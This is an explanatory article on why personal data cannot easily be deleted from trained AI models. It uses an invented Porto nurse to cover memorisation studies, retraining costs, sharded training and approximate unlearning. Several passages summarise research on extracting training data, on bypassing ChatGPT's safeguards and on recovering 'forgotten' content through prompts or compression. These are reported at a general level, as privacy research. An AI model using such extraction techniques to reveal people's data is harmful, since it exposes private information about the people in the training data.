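# Compensating people for personal data that cannot be deleted from trained AI models

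## What happens to a person's data when a model is trained on it?

AI companies train their models on enormous collections of text, images and sound, which include a lot of personal data. European law defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so it can include forum posts and holiday photographs as well as names and phone numbers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure, which lets them require an organisation to delete their personal data on certain grounds. Some other jurisdictions, including California, have similar laws. This right works well for databases, where an organisation can find a person's record and remove it. But deleting a post or photograph from a company's files doesn't change a model already trained on it, and removing the data's effect from the model is expensive, uncertain or both.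 This has led to proposals that companies pay people for data that cannot be removed, and to arguments over how to calculate the amount.

Any such payment has to be for something, so it matters what a model keeps.

### From the record to the parameters

Ines Duarte is an invented nurse in Porto who has epilepsy, but nothing that happens to her data here is unusual. In 2019 she posted about her first seizure on a public patients' forum. In the spring of 2026 she spent an evening asking a chatbot how to tell her employer about her epilepsy. Her public Instagram account includes a photograph of her at her sister's wedding.

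Anyone can collect the forum post. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists public forums, blogs and posts among the company's sources. OpenAI's legal basis for this is legitimate interest, which under the GDPR requires no consent but leaves people a right to object. The company already has the chat, because Ines typed it into the company's own product. As for the photograph, Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023) confirms that the company trained the generative models it launched that September partly on public Facebook and Instagram posts, including photographs. In May 2025, Meta extended the practice to all adult users in Europe, including their old posts, according to *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a notice from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI).

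The companies clean the data before training. OpenAI filters out sites that aggregate personal information and removes duplicates. According to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detaches chats from the user's account identifier. This may protect Ines less than it sounds, because her chat itself mentions a nurse, a hospital in Porto and epilepsy.

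A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus code that uses them to turn an input into a prediction. At the start of training, its predictions are nonsense. A program cuts Ines's post into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them in. Given "I had my first seizure when I was", the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose it gives "nineteen", the word Ines wrote, a probability of 0.02. The program scores the error as the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here about 3.9; a perfect prediction would score zero. It then works out, for every parameter, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the error, and changes each one slightly in that direction. In symbols, the update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the error and η for a small step size.

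At each training step, the program averages the error over a batch of many passages, so the adjustment to the model from Ines's post is mixed with adjustments from strangers' recipes and court reports. The program then moves on to the next batch, and it may never process her post again unless other websites have copied it.

Ines's chat goes through much the same process later, when the company further trains a model that can already write. The forum post has already helped set the numbers that this training adjusts. The photograph goes to an image model, which learns how pixels relate to one another and to captions. Again, a program measures the model's error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. At the end, the company has a file of numbers, no part of which is labeled with Ines's name.

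A trained model's file is also far smaller than its training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters, about 32 gigabytes on disk, trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes. To measure how much a parameter can store, they trained small models on random strings of bits. These strings contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing information about them. GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that holds for the larger model (theirs had at most 1.5 billion parameters), it can store about 29 billion bits in total. That is about 0.002 bits per training token on average, or a fifth of a bit for a 100-token post.

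On average, then, a model has hardly any room for Ines's data, but models do not memorise all data equally. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that memorisation scores cluster at the high and low extremes in every model examined.

### Three meanings of "in the model"

People who say that Ines's data is "in the model" can mean quite different things by it.

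They may mean that the model can reproduce what she wrote, word for word or nearly so, or generate her photograph. This is the most obvious kind of memorisation, the field's term for a model retaining specific training content in a form that someone can reproduce or infer.

They may mean that the model can supply facts about her, including facts that nobody ever wrote down. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes information that training data states outright from latent information, which a model can derive by combining pieces of information. In the paper's example, one text says Carlos is going to Susan's house for a party on Thursday and another says Susan lives in Philadelphia, so a model can conclude that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. Similarly, a model could infer that Ines has epilepsy without her own post, by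 combining a staff list with a colleague's post about a nurse on the ward who has the condition.

Or they may mean only that her post, along with a vast number of other passages, changed the parameters a little. The model is perhaps slightly more likely to follow "seizure" with "medication", but nobody could identify which part of that change came from her post. Morris and colleagues predict that developers have trained most modern language models on too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether an average record was in the training set.

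Deletion suits the reproducible text. Bogen and colleagues explain that removal works on discrete pieces of training data, which someone can find and take out before training begins. A model trained without Ines's post could not have memorised it. The model would also be free of the post's diffuse influence, which computer scientists usually state as the goal, though nobody could see the difference for an ordinary post. The inferable facts are harder to remove because they can survive in other people's records. Similarly, Bogen and colleagues note that a developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and the model might still draw something resembling him.

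### How much models memorise, and what they memorise

The idea that a model might reveal its training data predates chatbots. *Algorithms that remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018) collected the early evidence for lawyers. In one experiment, researchers reconstructed faces from a face-recognition system well enough that skilled online workers could pick the right person out of a line-up 95% of the time. In another, researchers could tell whether a given person's record had been used to train a model of hospital discharges. Veale and colleagues knew of no such attack outside research. In early work on language models, Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of verbatim training sequences, some of them rare and sensitive, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). By 2023, Nasr and colleagues had recovered gigabytes of training text from various models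 and bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards, according to *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025).

Such results can overstate how much a model has memorized. The usual test gives the model the first fifty tokens of a hundred-token passage from its training data and checks whether it produces the other fifty exactly. A model might pass because the continuation was easy to guess, or because the text was already in the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) demonstrates the second problem with instructions to repeat a passage. Capable models repeat text from the training data and comparable text from outside it at essentially the same rate, so their success comes from copying the prompt. The paper's remedy is to also run every test on matched text that the model cannot have seen, and to count only the difference as memorization.

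The best controlled evidence on personal data comes from *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and planted invented biographies and chat logs in the training data, each appearing between 1 and 256 times. They then simulated attacks to extract the personal details. When a biography appeared 16 times in the smaller corpus and the attacker already knew most of the person's details, the larger model supplied the missing one almost every time. Attackers who knew only the name were much less successful. Memorization also varied by type of detail, such as occupation, email address or identity code, so the model could retain one fact from a document but not another.

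The chat logs leaked less, and mostly in one direction. Given a username, the 8-billion-parameter model barely beat chance at choosing the matching personality from ten. Given the personality, it chose the right username 34% of the time for chats that had appeared 64 times, compared with 10% for guessing. Wei and colleagues treat all these figures as lower bounds, since a better attack might extract more.

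*FictionalQA* (2025) calls the effect of repetition on memorisation the most widely corroborated result in the literature. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) cites work in which models generated ten times as much memorised text when their developers left duplicates in the training data. When Wei and colleagues planted differently worded versions of the same biography, the larger model became better at answering questions about the person from the name alone than it had been with exact copies, at least at high repeat counts. People whose stories are retold by others could therefore be at greater risk of having their data memorised.

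A model can copy a passage even if it appeared only once in the training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined passages that open models copied from their training data and counted how often the first fifty tokens of each occurred there. When a model named Comma wrote without a prompt, the median was 25 occurrences. Of the passages it copied, 40% occurred a hundred times or more, and 18% occurred exactly once.

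Memorisation also rises almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, according to *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, and larger models need fewer repetitions to memorise something. Better models do not necessarily memorise more. In the same comparison, the newer OLMo 3 models memorise less than OLMo 2 models of equal size. Models also memorise each record less well when there is more training data. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, models memorised a password that appeared once in a small corpus better than the same password in a large one.

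A record counts as rare if little else in the training data resembles it, however often the record itself is repeated. A model can predict an ordinary sentence from thousands of similar ones, but if it can complete an odd one, with a strange name or a phone number in it, it has probably memorised that sentence. The evidence that rarity increases memorisation is thinner than the evidence for repetition. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* cites a finding that, within groups of similar languages, models memorise more from those with less text available. But Wei and colleagues expected passages from popular books to be memorised more than passages from obscure ones and found almost no difference.

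Timing may matter most for Ines. When Wei and colleagues planted text only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised it. When they planted it only in the last quarter, the model leaked more of it than when they spread it throughout. Her chat, which enters late, could therefore be more exposed than her forum post. This is a guess, because they ran the timing test on their smallest models, and they note that memorisation works differently when a developer fine-tunes a finished model.

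Large commercial systems can also reproduce text they were trained on. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports obtaining long stretches of some novels almost word for word, though most attempts yielded a tenth of the book or less. Ines's post will most likely never come out verbatim, because a single forum post isn't copied across the internet the way a famous novel is, but she has no practical way to check.

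### Why deleting the record leaves the model unchanged

Suppose a clerk calculates the average height of a thousand people, writes it down, and then burns one person's card. The written average stays the same. Training works similarly, but with billions of numbers, called parameters. Once the program has used Ines's post to adjust the parameters, it doesn't use the post again, and neither does the finished model when it answers a question. Deleting the post doesn't change the parameters, because nothing links them back to it.

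A person's post can't be subtracted from a trained model as it could be from an average, because every later training step started from parameters that the post had already changed. Undoing that first change would leave all its effects on later steps in place. Bogen and colleagues write that nobody can cleanly find and delete one example in a model's parameters. A company can train a new model without the post, but it would have to pay for the training.

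### What the companies tell users

OpenAI tells the public that its models "do not store or retain copies" of their training data. This is right as a description of the model file, but the extraction results show that a model may still reproduce some of that data. On the same page, OpenAI says it removes duplicates to reduce the risk of repeating training data, which suggests that the risk is real.

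According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on a consumer's conversations until the user opts out, after which it will not train on new ones. The document does not mention models the company has already trained. If a user who has opted out clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation.

Anthropic is more candid, warning in *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* that a user's data "will still be included" in training that has already started and in finished models. Turning the setting off does stop the company from using previously stored chats in future training runs, a broader promise than OpenAI's wording. Anthropic began training on consumer chats in 2025. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reported that the company would keep chats for five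 years if users agreed and would exclude deleted conversations from future training.

Google does not train on future chats when a user turns off the Keep Activity setting, unless the user sends feedback, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. If a human reviewer has already seen a chat, Google keeps the stored record for up to three years even if the user deletes the chat, though it detaches the record from the user's account.

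None of these settings affects the forum post, because Ines never gave it to an AI company. She would need to make an erasure request instead. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes a process that stops information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. This amounts to output suppression, which blocks a model from stating something but leaves its parameters unchanged. She must send links to chats in which the information appears, give reasons and prove her identity, and OpenAI then weighs her privacy against interests such as freedom of expression. Anthropic accepts similar requests but does not link personal data in its training material to particular individuals. This protects their privacy, but Anthropic warns that it also limits its ability to find their data.

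Regulators describe the result similarly. The Hamburg authority told Meta's users that training data is "irrevocably incorporated" into models and that an objection affects only future training. An objection also doesn't cover photographs on other people's accounts, so if Ines's sister posted the same wedding picture, Ines has to ask her sister to object or take it down. Malta's regulator, the IDPC, adds in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* that this permanence may conflict with the right to erasure, though whether a model legally contains personal data is disputed.

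Ines can get her chat and photograph deleted from the servers that hold them and, with some persistence, the forum post too. Deleting them doesn't change the models already trained on them, and her right to deletion often fails when applied to those models.

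## Can the data be removed by retraining all or part of the model?

A company that wants to remove Ines's forum post from its model can train a new model from scratch without it. Computer scientists call this exact unlearning, and they also use the term for schemes that retrain only the part of a model that the post could have affected. Exact unlearning removes the post's influence, but it is extremely expensive for the models most people use, and the company has to find the data first.

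### Why full retraining is the standard

Training starts from random parameters and shuffles the passages, so a company that trains twice on the same data gets two different models. Training without Ines's post could likewise produce a range of models, some more likely than others. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines a method as unlearning a record if the models it produces have exactly the same probability distribution as models trained without the record. Retraining from scratch without the record meets this definition automatically.

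The same randomness prevents anyone from confirming a deletion by inspecting the parameters, since two models trained on the same data can differ. Models trained on different data can also match. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) illustrates this with points that lie exactly on a straight line, where removing one point doesn't change the line that a program fits to the rest. The only convincing evidence is therefore the deletion procedure, or as Liu puts it, "the algorithm is the proof." That may satisfy the company's engineers, but Ines would have to trust the company or an auditor who had access to the training run.

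Differential privacy is a popular alternative in which the developer adds noise during training to limit how much any one record can change the model. Bourtoule and colleagues rejected it as a form of deletion because the limit is never zero. If no record could have any effect, the model couldn't learn anything.

*AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, Shrishak's expert report for the European Data Protection Board (which doesn't necessarily share its views), also treats full retraining as the method that effectively implements the right to erasure. Shrishak adds that the developer must still have the training data. The developer must also find every copy of what it wants to remove. If another website has quoted Ines's post and the company misses the quotation, it will pay for a full retraining and the new model will still learn from her words.

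### What a retraining costs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources used to build AI, estimates that xAI spent about $490 million training Grok 4, a 2025 model. The group multiplied an estimated 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips by a rental price of roughly $2 an hour. The number of hours is based largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague, so the true cost could be quite different.

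Newer models probably cost more to train. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's figures up to July 2026, which show that the cost of the most expensive training run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. In 2024, Epoch AI predicted that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Outsiders can't easily check this. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest computation estimate, but Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones.

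If a model cost as much to train as Grok 4, retraining it to remove one forum post would cost $490 million. Retraining separately for each of a thousand requests would cost $490 billion. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. But a company can satisfy a thousand requests with a single run, which brings the cost down to $490,000 per request. With a million requests, it would be $490 each.

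The largest companies could therefore afford one extra run a year. If Anthropic's runs cost about as much as Grok 4's, an extra one would take a little over 1% of its annual spending. A company would also not have to repeat the research behind the original model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. If the company was going to train a new model that year anyway, the requests would add only the cost of finding and filtering out the data.

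Small models are much cheaper to retrain. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 7 billion parameters on 512 H100 chips in three days, which would cost about $75,000 at $2 per chip per hour. A hospital that has trained a small model on patient records has a much weaker excuse for not retraining it than OpenAI has for GPT-6.

### Training in shards

Bourtoule and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed for exact unlearning by changing how the developer initially trains the model. They called their method SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated.

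Suppose a company splits its training data at random into 20 equal shards and trains a separate part-model on each. The part-models exchange no information during training, so Ines's post can only affect the one whose shard contains it. When a user submits an input, the company runs all 20 part-models and combines their answers, in the simplest version by majority vote. When Ines asks for deletion, the company removes her post from its shard and retrains only that shard's part-model.

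The company can reduce retraining a bit more by dividing each shard into slices. It adds the slices to the training one at a time and saves a copy of the partly trained model after each. If Ines's post is in the eighth slice, the company can go back to the copy it saved after the seventh and retrain from there. On average, this reduces the retraining needed for a single deletion by up to a third. The company has to store all those copies, but accuracy doesn't suffer if it adjusts the length of training.

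The same method would help with Ines's chat, which the company used in fine-tuning, a late stage of training. If the company kept a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, it could restart from there without repeating the far larger first stage. Liu considers fine-tuning data much more tractable than data from the first stage.

With 20 shards, one deletion costs about 5% of a full training run, before any savings from slicing. At Grok 4's price that is still about $25 million. If the company handles K deletions together and they fall at random among S shards, the expected share of shards it must retrain is 1 − (1 − 1/S)^K. With 20 shards this becomes 1 − 0.95^K, which grows quickly:

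| Deletions | Cost if handled together (share of a full run) | Cost if handled one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 64% | 100% |
| 60 | 95% | 300% |

By 60 deletions, the company might as well retrain the whole model. Bourtoule and colleagues found that, in general, the gains from sharding disappear once there are about three requests per shard. They thought this was acceptable because they expected few requests, citing work that estimated around one per million records. But at that rate, a company that trains on ten billion documents would get ten thousand requests.

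More shards would help only up to a point, because each part-model would get less data. To keep the retraining for a thousand deletions at 5% of a full run, a company would need about 19,500 shards. If it had 15 trillion tokens of training data, each part-model would get fewer than 800 million, less than a thousandth of what Shi and colleagues used for their small model.

The calculation also assumes that each request concerns one record. One person who has written 60 posts on the patients' forum could force the company to retrain 95% of the shards, unless the company had put all her posts in the same shard. To do that, the company would need to know which posts were hers, and Anthropic, for one, doesn't make that link.

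### What sharding does to the model

Each part-model in SISA is trained on only a fraction of the data, which can make it much less accurate. Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards and 50 slices on tasks where a model sorts inputs into categories. On two simple tasks, one using shopping records and the other photographs of house numbers, it lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. It handled 8 deletions 4.6 times as fast as full retraining on the first task, and 18 deletions 2.5 times as fast on the second. On ImageNet, a harder task with a thousand categories of picture, it handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast, and the correct category was among the model's top five guesses 19 percentage points less often.

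They got most of this accuracy back by starting from a model already trained on public data and sharding only the data used to train it further for a new task. With ten shards, top-five accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point. Many developers work this way, but it only helps if nobody asks to delete anything from the public data, which for a chatbot includes Ines's forum post.

SISA is a bad fit for large language models, which owe much of their ability to their size and the amount of data they are trained on. Liu gives this as the main argument against splitting them up. Twenty part-models of the original size would also need about twenty times as much computation for every answer. Sharding could even make memorisation worse, because models memorise a record better when they have less other data to learn from, as Wei and colleagues found in the experiments above. Nobody seems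 to have tested whether this happens with SISA.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, lists two main ways around the trade-off: dividing up the data more cleverly, and retraining only adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters attached to a model. To do the first, a company could put the people most likely to request deletion in the same few shards. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that this could make the model less fair, since people whom a model treats badly may be more likely to want their data out. Similarly, Shrishak points out that deletion in general tends to reduce accuracy more for minority groups, because real datasets already contain fewer examples of them.

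*IDSISA* (2026) speeds up the retraining of an affected part-model by also training it to imitate the part-models whose shards never contained the deleted data, a technique called distillation. If the deletions affect every shard, the company must retrain from scratch. With 20 shards and 60 scattered deletions, on average only about one shard would be unaffected.

### Parts that a company can switch off

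Shi and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, took a different approach with FlexOlmo. They first trained a shared model on a trillion tokens of general web text. The owner of a separate dataset then freezes a copy of this model and trains an additional module of parameters alongside it on 50 billion tokens of its own data. The owner shares the module without sharing the data. In the finished model, a component called a router selects which modules to use for each token at each layer.

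If an owner withdraws, the developer deletes that owner's module and its router entry. The removal is exact and needs no retraining because no other module was trained on that owner's data. When Shi and colleagues tested this by removing the news module, the model got worse at writing news stories but hardly changed at anything else.

FlexOlmo loses less quality than SISA does. In a test with four datasets, it averaged 47.8 across a range of benchmarks, compared with 51.5 for a similar model trained on all the data together using twice as much computation. With equal computation, FlexOlmo scored slightly higher. These models are small by commercial standards, so it is unclear whether the result would hold for a model like GPT-6.

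FlexOlmo could serve a newspaper, a hospital group or a large website, but it probably could not serve Ines. Her post is about 100 tokens long, and each module was trained on 50 billion. Each module also has roughly 4 billion parameters, so giving a thousand people one each would add about 4 trillion. The researchers trained one module on all their Reddit posts and comments, so a developer could remove Reddit as a whole but would have to retrain that module to remove one user's comments. Retraining one module takes less computation than retraining everything, but it is essentially the same approach as SISA.

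Data in the shared model is harder to remove. Shi and colleagues trained that model on Common Crawl, a huge public copy of the web, so a post on an open patients' forum would most likely end up there. Removing the post would mean retraining the shared model and then every module, because the owners trained their modules on top of it.

Individuals have a better chance of getting their data removed if it was used for fine-tuning, as chats sometimes are. *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025) proposes fine-tuning a model separately on each dataset and merging the results, so that removing one dataset never requires retraining on more than one. The record stored for each dataset is about a thirty-second of the model's size, or one gigabyte for the 32-gigabyte model in the previous section. If a company treated each user's chats as a dataset, the records for a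 million users would take up about a petabyte, which a large company could afford. It is unclear whether a model merged from a million tiny pieces would be any good, and most people's chats are probably too short to teach a model much on their own.

### Waiting for the next model

The cheapest remaining option is for the company to delete the data from its files, leave it out of the next model, and eventually retire the old one. AI companies train new models regularly to stay competitive, and Liu suggests that they could satisfy a year's worth of deletion requests each time. Lawmakers could make this compulsory and set the deadlines. Shrishak describes a stricter version, in which the company also retires the model once enough requests have built up. Until then, training with differential privacy keeps each person's effect on the model small. However, differential privacy tends to make large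 models worse, and Liu considers it impractical for the first stage of training.

The wait can last years. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and kept it in ChatGPT until April 2025, and developers could still use it in their own products after that. Suppose a company starts a training run in January, Ines asks for deletion in February, and the company releases the model in July and keeps it for two years. Her data would stay in use for almost two and a half years after her request, even if the company kept its promises.

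A company may also keep a model after retiring it. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the parameters of every model it releases to the public for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons were unrelated to privacy, but anything a retired model has memorised will remain on the company's servers. A company can't retire a model whose parameters it has published for download, because other people have copies.

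Replacing a model with a new one has a privacy advantage over retraining it to remove one person's data. Shrishak points out that someone who can query a model before and after a deletion may be able to work out what the company deleted. If Ines's post were the only difference between the two models' training data, her request could expose what she wanted to hide. Her deletion is much harder to detect if the new model's training data also differs in billions of other records.

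But a company may build its next model by continuing to train an old one, which is much cheaper than starting again. Shi and colleagues did this in a later experiment, when they built a version of FlexOlmo on a model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. A model built this way starts with whatever the old one learned from Ines's post. A company that promises to leave her data out of "future training" can keep that promise and still release models shaped by her data for years. To know whether her data was gone, she would have to know when the company last trained from scratch, and companies don't usually announce this.

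Even a model retrained from scratch without the post could be affected by it, if the old model wrote some of the new model's training text. Developers now use existing models to write training material for new ones, known as synthetic data, and Epoch AI lists generating it among the uses of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. *IDSISA* guards against this indirect influence by letting a retrained part-model imitate only part-models that were never trained on the deleted data. To meet Bourtoule and colleagues' definition strictly, a company would have to discard all the synthetic data the old model wrote, or generate it again with a model that was never trained on the post.

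For Ines's post, this effect is probably too small to measure. The post changed the old model slightly, and only a trace of that change would pass into the text the old model wrote. The risk is greater for something the old model has memorised, such as a phone number or an unusual story about a named person, because the model could write it out in full. The company would then have deleted the original from its files and put a copy back into the training data, with nothing to connect the copy to her request.

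## Do faster unlearning methods remove the data?

Approximate unlearning avoids retraining. The company instead adjusts its existing model's parameters, trying to get close to what retraining without Ines's post would have produced. In one experiment described below, this took about eight minutes on a single gaming graphics card. These methods can often stop a model from repeating the data in response to an ordinary question, but there is much less evidence that they remove it.

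### How close is close enough?

As with exact unlearning, the definition compares probabilities, because repeated retraining gives different models. Let Θ′ be the adjusted model and Θ_R a model retrained without the data. A method achieves (ε, δ)-approximate unlearning if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with Θ′ and Θ_R swapped. This is a popular way to measure closeness but not the only one, according to Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*. They insist only that the comparison is always with retraining.

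Suppose an auditor has a test for traces of Ines's post, and S is the set of models the test flags. If the test wrongly flags 10% of models that never trained on her post, the guarantee lets it flag at most e^ε × 10% + δ of the adjusted models, where δ is a small allowance for failure. Ignoring δ, that limit is about 11% when ε is 0.1, so the test is nearly useless for finding her post. The limit is about 74% when ε is 2, and it exceeds 100% when ε is 3, so the guarantee no longer restricts this test at all. If ε and δ are both zero, the definition becomes exact unlearning.

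Some methods come with a mathematical proof that they meet this condition. Most of these proofs assume that the training error is bowl-shaped with one lowest point, which isn't true of language models. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, tested methods with and without proofs. In each run, they randomly chose half of a pool of data batches, trained a model on that half and on data outside the pool, and applied the unlearning method to the chosen half. They then used a statistical test to guess from the finished model which batches they had chosen. If the unlearning had worked, the guesses would have been right about half the time.

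The test's success rate gives a minimum value for ε. This minimum was very small for the methods with proofs, but often exceeded 50 or 60 for the methods without them. At 50, e^ε is about 5 × 10²¹, so the guarantee is worthless. The experiments used an image dataset and Shakespeare's text, and the auditor knew the starting parameters and the order of the training data. An outsider with access to a commercial chatbot would detect much less.

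### Limiting each record's influence in advance

The ε and δ condition comes from differential privacy, which adds noise during training. It uses the same inequality to compare a model trained with a record to one trained without it, so the record's influence is already limited when a deletion request arrives. A company that had trained its model this way could argue that Ines's post never had enough influence to need removing. Bogen and colleagues note that some researchers accept this argument.

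Differentially private training computes an adjustment from each passage at every step, shrinks any that are too large, and adds random noise to their total. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained this way from scratch on 13 trillion tokens. Its privacy parameter ε is at most 2, so a test that flags 1% of models trained without a passage can flag at most about 7.4% of models trained with it. Google prompted the model with the openings of about a million training passages and detected no memorisation, but it did detect some in every Gemma model it had trained without differential privacy.

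The model performs about as well as ordinary models of its size did five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11%. Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 40%, and a slightly larger version of GPT-2, from 2019, scored 6%.

A model that can't learn much from any one record has trouble learning facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles, some of them about AI products newer than the model, and then had it write those articles. Without differential privacy, the original articles supported 37.7% of its claims. With differential privacy, the share was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, which is slightly below the 32.9% before fine-tuning. The private models learned a fact only if it recurred several times, and they filled the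 gaps with false statements. So the limit that would keep Ines's epilepsy out of a model would also keep out many facts that users want.

VaultGemma's guarantee also applies only to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to all of a person's data, and Google counts repeated sequences separately. A person's ε grows in proportion to the number of sequences that contain their data. If Ines's story appears in three sequences, her ε rises from 2 to 6, and e^ε rises from about 7 to about 400. Someone with 60 forum posts in different sequences would have an ε of 120. The guarantee is therefore weakest for people whose stories others copy, who are also the people whose data models are most likely to memorise.

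A company can't add differential privacy to a finished model. It could use the technique only for fine-tuning, which would protect Ines's chat but not a forum post the model had already memorised.

### What the fast methods change

Gradient ascent, the oldest approach for language models, flips the sign of the usual training update, to θ ← θ + η∇L(θ), and calculates the error L only on the data to be forgotten. If the model gives "nineteen" a probability of 0.6 after "I had my first seizure when I was", each step lowers that probability.

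But the error, −ln p, has no upper limit. The program can keep raising it long after the model has stopped producing the word, which damages the model's other abilities. Developers therefore usually add a second term for data they want to keep, so that the program minimises −L_forget + λL_retain, where λ sets the weight of that data. Even then, gradient ascent can push the word's probability below what it would be if the model had never seen the post. A model that had never trained on Ines's post might give "nineteen" a probability of 0.02, because it is a common enough age. If gradient ascent lowers that to one in a million, the oddly low number is a clue that her post was in the training data.

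The post's effects on later training also remain. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) finds that when a developer has trained a model in stages, a method that uses only the data to be forgotten, without knowing the model's training history, can't in general match retraining. Methods that also use the remaining data can avoid this limit, but they need more of that data the more varied it is, which makes them hard to use on large models.

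Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler version of gradient ascent that treats the passage as an answer the model should learn to avoid. It minimises (2/β) ln(1 + r^β), where r is the passage's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, and β is a constant the developer chooses. This quantity can't fall below zero, so the push to lower the probability weakens as r shrinks. With β at 1, when the probability is a tenth of its starting value, the push is about 18% as strong as gradient ascent's. The model stays usable for longer, but like gradient ascent, NPO acts on the model's output and doesn't trace what the post changed elsewhere. Other developers train the model to answer "I don't know", but Yoon and colleagues argue that this shouldn't count as unlearning at all.

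Other methods edit the parameters directly. A developer can fine-tune a copy of the model on the data, record how much each parameter changed, and subtract those changes from the original. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) lists this among several ways to cancel a chosen part of what a model has learned. A developer can also overwrite one fact with another, for example by training the model to state that Ines is in perfect health. This replaces private information about her with a false claim and leaves the post's other effects in the parameters.

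Output suppression leaves all of the post's influence in the model. The company might put a filter on the answers, add hidden instructions to each conversation, or use a second model to steer the choice of words. These methods cost little and are easy to reverse. But a filter has to specify what to block, so the company may have to keep a record linking Ines's name to epilepsy to stop the chatbot from mentioning it. If the company publishes the parameters, anyone who downloads them gets the model without the filter.

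### Does the data come back?

Gradient ascent may also be a form of suppression. *SoK* describes an experiment on three sets of similar invented data: one that researchers had made a model forget, one it had kept and one it had never seen. If the forgetting had worked, the model's internal activity on the forgotten set would have resembled its activity on the unseen set. Instead, its activity was similar on the kept and unseen sets but different on the forgotten set, so the model still distinguished the data it was supposed to have forgotten.

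The same survey reports that a little further training, even on unrelated material, can bring forgotten content back. In one study it cites, researchers recovered 54% of the forgotten knowledge using specially constructed prompts, without access to the model's parameters. Some recovery methods can make a model produce text it has never seen, so a successful recovery doesn't always show that the data was still there.

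Compression can have the same effect even when nobody is trying to recover the data. Companies often store a model's parameters with fewer bits, typically four, to make it cheaper to run. This rounds each parameter to one of a few permitted values. Suppose unlearning moves a parameter from 0.31 to 0.33, and the nearest permitted values are 0.3 and 0.4. Both versions round to 0.3, so the change disappears. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) describes how this can hide an unlearning update.

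Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven methods on an 8-billion-parameter model, trying to make it forget invented facts about 20 of 200 fictitious writers. Three of the methods, including NPO, hardly made the model forget anything, though every method was given the same settings and better tuning might have helped. The other four worked until the model was compressed. The table shows these results and those of a new method that they designed to survive compression.

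| Method | Accuracy on forgotten authors | Same, after 4-bit compression | Accuracy on other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 2.8% | 26.2% | 52.1% |
| SCRUB | 3.7% | 21.2% | 52.6% |
| SalUn | 1.1% | 5.1% | 54.1% |
| GradDiff | 0.8% | 15.1% | 51.0% |
| DurableUn-SAF (new method) | 4.0% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

The new method kept the data forgotten, but it also wiped out nearly everything the model had learned about the other 180 authors. The four older methods also did some damage. Another technique, which made the model forget almost nothing, scored 70% on those authors.

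Khan and Sohel also ran a membership test, which tries to tell training data from other data. A score of 0.5 means the test does no better than chance, which is what successful forgetting should produce. All four older methods scored 0.000. A test that is always wrong is as useful to an attacker as one that is always right, because the attacker can reverse its answers. The problem with gradient ascent's target is that the methods had made the model give the forgotten facts such low probability that they stood out.

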